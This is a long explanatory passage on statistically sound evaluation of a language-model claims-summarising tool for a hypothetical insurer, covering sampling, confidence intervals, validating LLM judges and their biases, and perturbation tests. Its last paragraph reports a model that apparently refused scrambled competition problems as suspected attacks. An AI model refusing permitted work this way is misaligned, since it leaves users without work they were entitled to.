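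Synthetic data can extend a small collection. IMDA suggests generating it from a "seed set" of good examples when real data are incomplete or poorly organised. If a language model writes the test files, however, the test may favour similar models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that smaller models are biased towards data they generated, though larger ones are not. Its own test, RIKER, avoids the problem by filling in fixed templates from a list of known facts, without a language model. The insurer could similarly insert an amendment that raises the excess from £250 to £500 on a known date, then vary the date of the loss, so that it knows the right answer for every file.

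Even a carefully made synthetic file is easier to read than most real ones. RIKER's designers therefore expect a system that can't find known facts in synthetic documents to fail on real ones, but they don't treat success as proof that it will work on real ones. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) examined tests of search systems in which language models had written the queries, judged the answers, or both. The resulting bias could seriously distort a system's absolute score but had less effect on comparisons between systems. Synthetic files may thus help the insurer choose between two models, but they are poor evidence that either one meets a 3% limit. The insurer should label every item with its origin and report results separately for each origin.

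### Naming slices and filling them

People who do the work can name many of the slices before testing starts. The insurer might ask its claims handlers which files new colleagues get wrong and which summaries they always check against the original. It would find other slices by looking at complaints and reopened claims. The list might include amended policies, claims by several people, handwritten evidence, documents in two languages and very long files.

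Each slice of the test set needs a definition that someone can apply before the model runs, such as "files in which the policy changed between the start of cover and the date of the loss" rather than "confusing files". The insurer's database can probably find these files, and if the model does badly on them, the application can send such files to a person. Handlers will mostly name things that confuse people, so the insurer will also have to search for failures that only a model would make.

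A random sample matches the mix of work, so it contains few rare files. The insurer would have to draw about 2,500 files at random to get 100 with amended policies. A stratified sample takes a set number of items from each slice, however rare the slice is. The insurer handles 2,000 files with amended policies a year, so it can pick 100 of those at random.

The overall score then needs a correction. Suppose the model gets 25 of 100 amended files wrong and 8 of 400 others. The raw error rate is 33 out of 500, or 6.6%, which is more than twice the rate in real use because amended policies make up 20% of the test but only 4% of the work. Weighting each slice's error rate by its share of the work, as before, gives about 2.9%.

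### Keeping part of the set secret

A holdout is the part of the test set that vendors and developers don't see until the final test. It guards against contamination and keeps developers from adjusting an application's instructions on the same files that produce the final score. Adjusting them on those files inflates the score, and luck alone can inflate it considerably.

Suppose a team tries 20 versions of the instructions, all with a true error rate of 3%, and tests each on the same 400 files. If the results varied independently, the best version would show an error rate of about 1.5%. Results on the same files tend to move together, so the real effect would be smaller, but the winning version would still look better than it is. Testing that version once on files that weren't used to choose it removes this bias.

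The insurer should divide the set by customer, so that two claims from the same household don't end up on opposite sides of the split. The holdout also needs enough files from each slice, since five amended policies are too few to test the 8% limit. Each time developers see the results and make changes, the holdout becomes a less reliable test, and eventually the insurer will need new files. The blind tests in NIST's AITE programme are based on the same principle.

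### How much a sample can show

Suppose the insurer draws 400 files at random and the model gets 2.9% of them wrong, or about 12. Another 400 files would give a slightly different result. The standard error measures this variation. For an error rate *p* in *n* files, it is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.029 × 0.971 / 400) ≈ 0.84 percentage points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, 1.6 points. This method assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, and with few errors they don't. The Wilson interval allows for that:

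(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96

The margin is about 1.7 points around a centre slightly above 2.9%, so the interval runs from 1.7% to 5.0%. Over 50,000 files, that range means between about 830 and 2,500 wrong summaries.

The difference between the two methods is small here but can be large in a slice. The same sample would contain about 16 amended policies. If the model got all 16 right, the bell-curve formula would give an error rate of zero with a margin of zero, as though the insurer had proved that the model never fails. In fact, a model that failed on 17% of amended policies would still get 16 in a row right about one time in twenty. With no failures in *n* files, the highest rate that the result allows at 95% confidence is

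1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses this 3/*n* rule for conventional software. By the same rule, a model that processes 300 files without a failure could still have an error rate of 1%.

Each failure raises the number of files needed to show that the failure rate is low. To show with 90% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 45 files if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two do. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates these figures for runs of software that has learned by trial and error to control simulated robots, but the arithmetic is the same.

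| Invented test of the insurer's model | Wrong | What the result allows, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 400 random files | 2.9% | 1.7% to 5.0% |
| 16 amended files | 0 | up to 17% |
| 16 amended files | 4 | 10% to 49% |
| 100 amended files | 25 | 17.5% to 34% |
| 300 files of any one kind | 0 | up to 1% |

If the true rate is 25%, the most likely result in 16 amended files is four failures, which is enough to show that the slice's failure rate exceeds the 8% limit. But there is a 40% chance of three or fewer, which would not be enough. If the insurer tests 100 amended files and 25 fail, the whole interval lies far above the limit, and the insurer has 25 bad summaries to study.

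IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, but says no number is right for every case. These sizes are reasonable for finding obvious problems, but a model that passes all 30 prompts could still have an error rate of nearly 10%, and one that passes all 50 could have a rate of nearly 6%. The insurer needs at least 36 results without a failure to show that the error rate on a slice is below 8%.

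The insurer must also decide in advance whether its limits apply to the measured failure rate or to the highest true rate consistent with the result. In a slice of 100 files, eight failures would meet the 8% limit on the measured rate. But an application that really failed on 10% of such files would pass that test about one time in three. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 8%, the insurer can accept at most three failures. The stricter rule makes sense for slices where mistakes change what a customer receives.

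Applying the stricter rule to the overall limit may be impractical. If an application's true error rate is 2%, the insurer would need to test about 1,600 files to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 3%. If the true rate is 2.9%, it would need about 180,000 files for the same chance, or more than three years of claims. When the rate is that close to the limit, the insurer would do better to improve the application than to keep testing it.

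Statisticians disagree about which formulas to use for error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the bell-curve method, which rests on the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, object that this method fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated 80,000 test results from models whose true accuracy they knew, with 3 to 100 items per test. The CLT intervals contained the true accuracy much less often than they should have. Wilson intervals did well even with very few items, as did Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with a starting assumption about the likely accuracy.

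The two positions are compatible for large tests, where the methods give similar results. But deployers' tests are rarely large, because expert marking is expensive. Bowyer and colleagues mention CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts that law students and lawyers labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million, or nearly $4,000 a contract. Using the Wilson formula adds no expense, so there is little reason to use the weaker formula.

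### Comparing two models on the same files

The insurer can learn more from the same files by comparing models directly. Suppose it runs models A and B on its 500 test files. A gets 33 wrong and B gets 21 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. Comparing only the two totals gives a difference of 2.4 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.09. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

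That calculation ignores that both models were tested on the same files. The 15 files that both models got wrong and the 461 that both got right don't help show which is better. This leaves 18 files that only A got wrong and 6 that only B got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these 24 files would be equally likely to fall in either group, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6, in either direction, would be about 0.02. The same results therefore give the insurer reasonable evidence that B is better on this test set.

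Miller calls this kind of pairing a "free" reduction in uncertainty. It works because models tend to do badly on the same items. In an example where two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Pairing requires the result for each file, so a buyer can't use it if a vendor supplies only an average.

Pairing doesn't make small tests powerful. Miller also gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a difference of δ between two models:

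*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *V* / δ²

Here *V* is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on an item. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of a false alarm, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *V* = 1/9, detecting a three-point difference takes about 969 items, and detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. The insurer should do this calculation before paying experts to mark anything. It may find that it can't afford to mark enough items to tell two similar models apart, in which case it could choose by price.

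The result also depends on the mix of files. Amended policies make up a fifth of this test set, so a model that is better only on those may score higher overall while doing slightly worse on ordinary claims. The insurer should compare models A and B on each type of file separately before deciding.

### Related items and false alarms

All these calculations assume that each item is independent of the others. Tests based on documents often break this assumption. Suppose the insurer asks ten questions about each of 40 summaries, such as whether the date, the excess and the amount claimed are right. It has 400 answers, but one unreadable scan could spoil ten of them. If ρ is the correlation between answers about the same file, and *m* is the number of answers per file, the 400 answers are worth only

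400 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.3 that is about 108, and the margin of error nearly doubles.

Miller measured the effect on real tests. The correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.10 times the usual one on RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages. The size of the correction is hard to guess, so the insurer has to calculate it from its own results.

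The simplest solution is to mark each summary as right or wrong and count files. A team that needs the individual answers can estimate its margin by repeatedly redrawing whole files from the sample, with all their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions and their paraphrases. It also cites Messing, who found that typical testing software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small. Such corrections need a fair number of files to work properly, and Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual ones fail in small tests. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculations, using methods that its designers say are all decades old.

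Testing many slices also makes it more likely that a good application will fail at least one by chance. Suppose the insurer names 20 slices and tests 100 files from each, and the application's true error rate is 5% in every slice, within the 8% limit. Each slice still has a 6% chance of producing nine or more failures. The chance that at least one slice does so is about 73%, so the insurer would probably delay the application.

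Statisticians have standard corrections for running many tests at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk of a false alarm by the number of tests, so 5% becomes 0.25% for each of 20 slices. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which studied how conditions such as web search change models' answers, used the Benjamini-Hochberg method for its main tests and labelled the rest exploratory.

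Such corrections also make real problems harder to detect, which matters here because missing a bad slice may mean hundreds of wrong payments. If the insurer has more files, it can draw another 100 from each suspicious slice. A false alarm like the one above has only a 6% chance of recurring, whereas a slice with a true error rate of 25% will almost certainly fail again. The insurer doesn't really need to retest the amended policies, because if their true error rate were 8%, the chance of 25 or more failures in 100 files would be less than one in a million.

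### These files, or all files like them

The insurer could run its 400 files through the model 50 times and learn almost exactly how well the model does on those files, but it would still be unsure how well the model would do on the next 50,000. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is its accuracy on the wider population of similar items that the test represents.

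One set of results can give nearly the same estimate for both, but with different margins of error. Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because a model may answer the same item differently on another run. The margin for generalised accuracy is wider because it also covers the chance that the tester could have drawn different items. Two models may therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without any good evidence that they differ on the kind of work it represents. The insurer's intervals above are for generalised accuracy, which is what a deployer nearly always wants to know.

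Keller and colleagues compare simple averages with a generalised linear mixed model, or GLMM, a statistical method that other sciences have long used. It estimates how able each language model is and how difficult each item is at the same time. In its simplest form, if *p* is the probability of a correct answer,

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the item's difficulty

The method treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a population of possible items, so each result helps to estimate several quantities. If most models fail on an item, it is probably hard, and another model's failure on it is weak evidence about that model.

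The researchers tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The GLMM gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to the simpler methods, with narrower margins of error. According to NIST's summary of the report, the GLMM also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for these models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The insurer's experts may be equally bad at predicting which files a model will get wrong.

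A GLMM can also separate differences between items from inconsistency on the same item. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Their answers to the table questions were more consistent from run to run, but their success varied more from question to question. A deployer with results like these would look for what the failed table questions had in common. More of the variation on the logic questions came from inconsistent answers, so running each of those questions several times might help more.

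NIST says that the advantages of such a model hold when it is "well specified", which in practice means that the formula has to suit the data. The simple version above assumes that an item that is hard for one language model is hard for all of them. The insurer's main problem may break that assumption, because one language model might misread amended policies while another handles them well. The usual version also assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve, which would fit badly if most files were easy and a small group were much harder. An analyst can add a separate term for amended policies, but only if somebody has already thought to treat them separately.

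Evaluators can check some of the assumptions behind GLMMs, and a failed check can reveal a badly designed test. But GLMMs need more data than a small deployer may have. If the insurer runs one model once on each file, it can't tell a difficult file from an unlucky run, and a Wilson interval for each slice will work just as well. Neither method can correct for a sample drawn from the wrong files. If last year's claims contain no pet insurance, the generalised accuracy estimated from them doesn't extend to pet insurance, however small the margin of error.

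## Checking the grader before trusting its marks

The hypothetical insurer's error rates and margins are reliable only if the marks on its test files are correct. If a grader passes wrong summaries, a bad application looks safe. Marking more files doesn't help, because the grader will make the same mistakes on those too. The insurer therefore has to test its grader before relying on the scores.

### Kinds of grader

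A fixed rule is the simplest grader. A program can compare the policy number in a summary with the insurer's database, or run generated code and check the result. It gives the same mark every time, but it checks only what its author thought of. The author can also get the rule wrong, as happened with the tests in SWE-bench.

Word-overlap scores, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an output shares with a reference answer. Biderman and colleagues say these scores are cheap to run and, in theory, fully reproducible. However, they measure wording rather than meaning. If the reference is "The excess is £500 from 3 June", the wrong summary "The excess is £250 from 3 June" shares six of its seven words, while the correct summary "Since 3 June the customer pays the first £500" shares only four.

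Trained scoring models are mostly language models that developers have retrained to return numbers instead of text. A reward model gives each answer a single score, and a typed decision model gives a probability for each option on a list, such as "right" and "wrong". An LLM judge is a language model that reads the marking rules, the file and the summary, and writes a verdict. Experts can notice problems that no rule mentions, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes too.

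Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report costs of 31 cents to $7.28 per 1,000 judgments for five LLM judges of 2026, and 2 to 20 cents for eight typed decision models. Each judgment compared two answers to a question, which are much shorter than a claim file. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, list prices of 15 cents to $5 per million tokens (short fragments of text) for 21 judges. At those prices, reading 50,000 invented claim files of 20,000 tokens each would cost between $150 and $5,000. At 15 minutes per summary, a claims handler would need 12,500 hours to check them all.

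| Grader | Main cost | Errors it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or running the code | Writing the rule | Anything the rule doesn't cover |
| Word-overlap score | Writing a reference answer for every item | One wrong figure in an otherwise matching sentence |
| Trained scoring model | Cents per 1,000 short judgments | Errors that the underlying language model would miss |
| LLM judge | Up to several dollars per 1,000 short judgments | Errors that the judge would make itself |
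| Expert | Working time | Slips through tiredness, and errors in pages the expert didn't open |

The insurer can combine rules, an LLM judge and expert marking. If the application puts the excess in a fixed field, a rule can compare it with the terms in force on the date of the loss and catch many errors on amended policies without using the judge. The LLM judge can mark the rest, and experts can mark a sample of the same answers to find out how often the judge is wrong.

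### How to validate an LLM judge

1. Write one set of marking rules for the experts and the judge, with as few categories as possible. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert and a judge labelled what models did with a claim after a user disputed it. Their agreement, on the scale from chance (0) to perfect (1), rose from 0.52 to 0.67 when the researchers merged "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced".

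2. Have two experts mark the same sample separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs plenty of wrong summaries. A random 400 would contain about 12, and if the judge caught eight of those, its true catch rate could be anywhere from 39% to 86%. The insurer can add wrong summaries from earlier tests, as long as experts found them and not the judge.

3. Measure how often the experts agree before they discuss their differences. If they often disagree, rewrite the rules and start again. One expert isn't enough. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three LLM judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. The two annotators had different samples, but one judge was also stricter than the second annotator about borderline claims.

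4. Settle the remaining disagreements, with a third expert if necessary, and compare the judge with the agreed marks in each slice. Include summaries that the judge cleared. Kelly and colleagues had another company's model recheck the answers that their judge had marked wrong, and it questioned about 3% of them. A check like that can't find wrong answers that the judge passed, which may be the more common mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found that judges reliably approve right outputs but often miss wrong ones.

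5. Repeat the comparison after any change of judge or marking rules. A new judge can mark the files that experts have already labelled, so this costs little. A new summarising model needs fresh expert marks, because a judge may find one model's errors easier to spot than another's.

A good record on public tests doesn't replace this work. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the judge has to match people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where it has to identify the correct answer.

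### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose the insurer validates a judge and finds that it catches 70% of wrong summaries and clears 97% of right ones. The first figure is the judge's sensitivity and the second is its specificity. Over a year's files, the judge would produce these results:

| Invented insurer | Judge flags | Judge clears | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries | 1,022 | 438 | 1,460 |
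| Right summaries | 1,456 | 47,084 | 48,540 |
| All summaries | 2,478 | 47,522 | 50,000 |

The judge flags 4.96% of the files. About 59% of its flags are false alarms, and it misses 30% of the real errors. It agrees with the experts on 96% of files, but a judge that flagged no files would agree with them on 97%.

Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

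κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept their own totals for each mark but assigned the marks at random. For the insurer's judge, *p*ₒ is 0.962 and *p*ₑ is 0.924, so κ is 0.50, compared with zero for the judge that clears everything.

Kappa also depends on the proportion of wrong summaries in the sample. If half were wrong, the same judge would have a κ of 0.67, although it would be no better at telling right summaries from wrong ones. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that proportion in this way, so the insurer should report all three measures.

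### Correcting the error rate

Taken at face value, the judge's 4.96% would fail the insurer's 3% limit, although the true rate of 2.9% meets it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

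= (0.0496 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 2.9%

The top line removes the 3% of files that the judge would flag even if every summary were right. Dividing by the bottom line scales up what is left to allow for missed errors. (Lee and colleagues count correct answers as the thing to detect, so their sensitivity is the insurer's specificity.) The correction fixes the total but doesn't identify the 438 wrong summaries that the judge cleared.

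It also adds uncertainty, because the insurer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity only from a sample. An error of one percentage point in the specificity estimate is enough to change the release decision. The same flags would imply an error rate of 1.5% if the true specificity were 96%, and 4.4% if it were 98%.

Suppose experts mark 400 random files and the judge marks all 50,000. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The experts' 400 marks on their own have a standard error of 0.84 points, so the insurer would get a better overall estimate by ignoring the judge. If the judge's specificity were 99.5%, the corrected standard error would be about 0.75 points, lower than the experts' 0.84. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on people's votes in Chatbot Arena and found none good enough to beat human marks alone.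 On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, prefers a method called PPI++, which starts from the experts' marks and uses the judge to adjust them:

error rate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on all files − judge's rate on the experts' files)

If the judge flags a larger share of the full 50,000 than of the experts' 400, those 400 were probably a little easier than usual, so the estimate rises. The weight λ shrinks towards zero when the judge is poor, which limits the harm it can do to the estimate. For the insurer, the best λ is about 0.4, which reduces the standard error from 0.84 to about 0.72 points.

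The judge can also save experts' time. An expert who reads 100 of the summaries it flags will find about 41 wrong ones to study, compared with three in a random 100.

### A judge that is worse in one slice

A correction based on overall figures fails if the judge is unusually bad at marking the slice in question. Suppose the insurer's judge catches 96% of the errors in ordinary files but only 20% of those in files with amended policies. It still catches 70% overall, and the overall estimate is still 2.9%. In the amended files, where a quarter of the summaries are wrong, the judge flags

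0.20 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 0.75 = 7.25%

Correcting this with the overall sensitivity of 70% gives 6.3%. The true rate is 25%, but the slice appears to meet the 8% limit, so the insurer releases the application.

This could easily happen, because the judge reads the same amended policy that the summarising model got wrong, and it can mix up the old and new terms in the same way.

Using the slice's own sensitivity gives the right answer of 25%, but the insurer can't measure that sensitivity well. If experts mark 100 amended files and find 25 errors, of which the judge caught five, the judge's true sensitivity on the slice could be anywhere between 9% and 39%. By then, the experts' marks have already shown that the slice fails. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that can estimate a judge's error rates separately for different parts of a test. *A CaLLM Judge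 is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects bias group by group, but its guarantees weaken for rare groups, which have less data. For a small slice where errors have serious consequences, the insurer should rely on experts.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Fiedler used two LLM judges to compare Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but both judges were much worse at marking its answers than Qwen's, and their raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. PPI++, which used separate expert marks for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points, as no method can fully correct a comparison when the judge is this poor.

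### Biases in LLM judges

Researchers usually look for bias by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues took pairs of answers in which one was better, altered the order, length, tone or another feature, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same request twice.

Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% and 21% of verdicts for two LLM judges from 2024, but at most 6% for the five from 2026. Weaker judges are still affected. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts by a very small Qwen model and 12% to 15% of those by larger MiniMax models. This bias arises only when a judge compares two outputs, as the insurer's might when choosing between models A and B. The remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count a changed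 verdict as a tie.

Repeating a request in the same order won't reveal order bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B had the largest order bias of their 21 judges, even though it was among the most consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. They recommend at least three runs as well as swapping the order.

The evidence on length is more mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but averages can hide opposite effects. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models favoured longer answers, a Claude model favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues (2026) penalised good answers that contained padding. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), which tested 15 judges, helps explain these differences. Judges marked down obvious filler, but several favoured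 answers that seemed to have more substance. Such a judge might prefer summaries with more detail than claims handlers want.

Emotional wording may be a bigger problem. When Lukassen and colleagues used versions of the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also affected the 2026 LLM judges. The rewriting may have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

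Judges can also favour models from their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of older open models judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Every family judged every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, partly because Qwen's answers were better. To account for differences in quality, the researchers compared how much support the same family's answers received from different judges. All four families still favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since the judges found text from their own family easier to predict.

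*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families but Llama and Mistral judges didn't, so this bias varies between judges and tests. The insurer can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different company than the model that writes the summaries.

Unfortunately, models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which resembles checking a summary against a file. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth only

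9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. This is the same discount that applies to several answers about one claim file. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong on about 9% of items.

People disagreed on many of Kohli's items, so a panel might do better on clear facts. But the insurer shouldn't take agreement among several judges as proof that they are right. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research by Kim and colleagues on more than 350 models, which found that the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when different companies made them.

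### When people disagree about the right mark

On some tasks an LLM judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had six annotators check responses for particular kinds of bad behaviour, and reports a κ of 0.71 between its judge and the annotators and 0.76 between pairs of annotators. Judges are also fairly consistent. The judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues (2026) repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions. LLM judges can also mark every file instead of a few hundred, so there is a good case for using them where the marking rules are clear.

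But matching human agreement means little if people barely agree with each other. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), human readers labelling astronomy research questions agreed with each other at a κ of only 0.17, while two leading models from different vendors agreed at 0.60. Testing the models only against each other would have made the labels seem fairly reliable.

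*AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, has a similar weakness. A model that marked at random began to pass when agreement between people fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Leaving disputed items out of the validation sample, however, would overstate how well the judge performs. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on only about a quarter of the items, and judges did better the more the annotators agreed.

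Sometimes more than one mark is reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual way to select a judge is to make raters choose one answer and treat their combined result as correct. The judge selected this way performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable answers. The insurer could let its experts record when either mark is defensible, and report those files separately.

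It should also mark false statements and omissions separately. Two handlers can look up whether the excess was £250 or £500 on the date of the loss, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a missing letter could have changed the decision. If they disagree about omissions in 10% of files, the insurer can't show that fewer than 3% of its summaries leave out something important, however consistent the judge is.

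## Repeating runs and changing inputs

Each grade, even from a perfect grader, covers only one run on one version of a file. The hypothetical insurer also needs to know whether the model would get the same file right again, and whether it would still do so if an irrelevant detail changed. Testers can check the first by repeating the run and the second by using perturbations, which are controlled changes to an input whose effect on the right answer the tester knows in advance.

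### Three kinds of behavioural test

Behavioural testing comes from software engineering, where it means checking what a program does with chosen inputs without looking at how it works inside. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted it to language software with a method they called CheckList. The tester draws a grid with an ability in each row, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and fills it with three kinds of test:

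- A minimum functionality test uses many simple examples of one behaviour, with known answers.
- An invariance test changes the input in a way that should leave the answer alone.
- A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction.

The method was tried on Google's commercial service for judging whether text is positive or negative. In one test, the service misjudged 76.4% of simple negated sentences such as "I didn't love the food". Swapping one place name for another changed 20.8% of its verdicts. Adding an insult such as "You are lame" to a customer's message should never make the verdict more positive, but it did in 34.6% of cases.

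That service is long out of date, but the method still works. The team behind another commercial product used CheckList and found new faults in a model they had already tested extensively. In a second trial, people who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests as people who didn't, and found almost three times as many faults.

The insurer could start with one test of each kind.

| Kind of test | Invented input | Correct result |
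|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A two-page file with an excess of £250, an amendment that raises it to £500 on 3 June, and a loss on 10 June | The summary gives £500 |
| Invariance | A real file, before and after swapping the order of two letters about a repair appointment | Both summaries give the same excess, date of loss and amount claimed |
| Directional expectation | The two-page file again, with the loss moved to 27 May | The summary now gives £250 |

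The check needs all three files, because a model that always reports the original excess would pass the invariance test and get the third file right, and one that always reports the latest excess would fail only on the third.

Invariance tests take little work because the insurer can run them on files that nobody has marked. It only has to compare the two outputs, and it should compare their facts rather than their wording.

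The insurer also has to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose the excess the model states changes in 6% of files when the insurer swaps the letters, and in 5% when it sends the identical file twice. Subtracting the second rate from the first leaves only one percentage point to attribute to the order of the letters. Lukassen and colleagues made the same subtraction when they measured bias in LLM judges.

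### Checking that a change is really irrelevant

The best-known numerical example of this kind of test is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K set into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers but the same steps to the solution. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning.

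Later work has weakened both results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the models with a GLMM, a statistical method that separates a model's ability from the difficulty of the items. Only eight models performed significantly differently on the new versions of the problems. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder and explained the difference for four of the eight.

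*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test with the extra clause on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were not public, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, of which GPT-5.5 judged only 117 to be truly irrelevant. One of the rejected clauses gave last month's price for an item, which a reader might reasonably use. With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. With the 117, it fell by at most two percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. A sample of 117 could be too small to detect a small real effect. A second model accepted three times as many clauses, and the drop with those was also indistinguishable from chance.

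The insurer could easily make the same mistake by assuming that the driver's name in a motor claim is irrelevant. If the policy covers only named drivers, changing the name could change the correct decision. A claims handler should therefore confirm that each type of change is irrelevant before the insurer counts a changed answer as an error.

Strong models now handle most rewording well. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested 34 models on reworded secondary-school problems. Accuracy fell by 9% to 11% for the smaller models, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed fairly stable. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 changes to competition problems, some of which distorted the text severely. Open-weight models lost the most accuracy. Most leading closed models did well, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average. The paper attributes this to safety training that led the model to treat scrambled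 text as an attack. A deployer that finds a drop like this should check how many of the failures are refusals, since refusals and wrong answers need different remedies.

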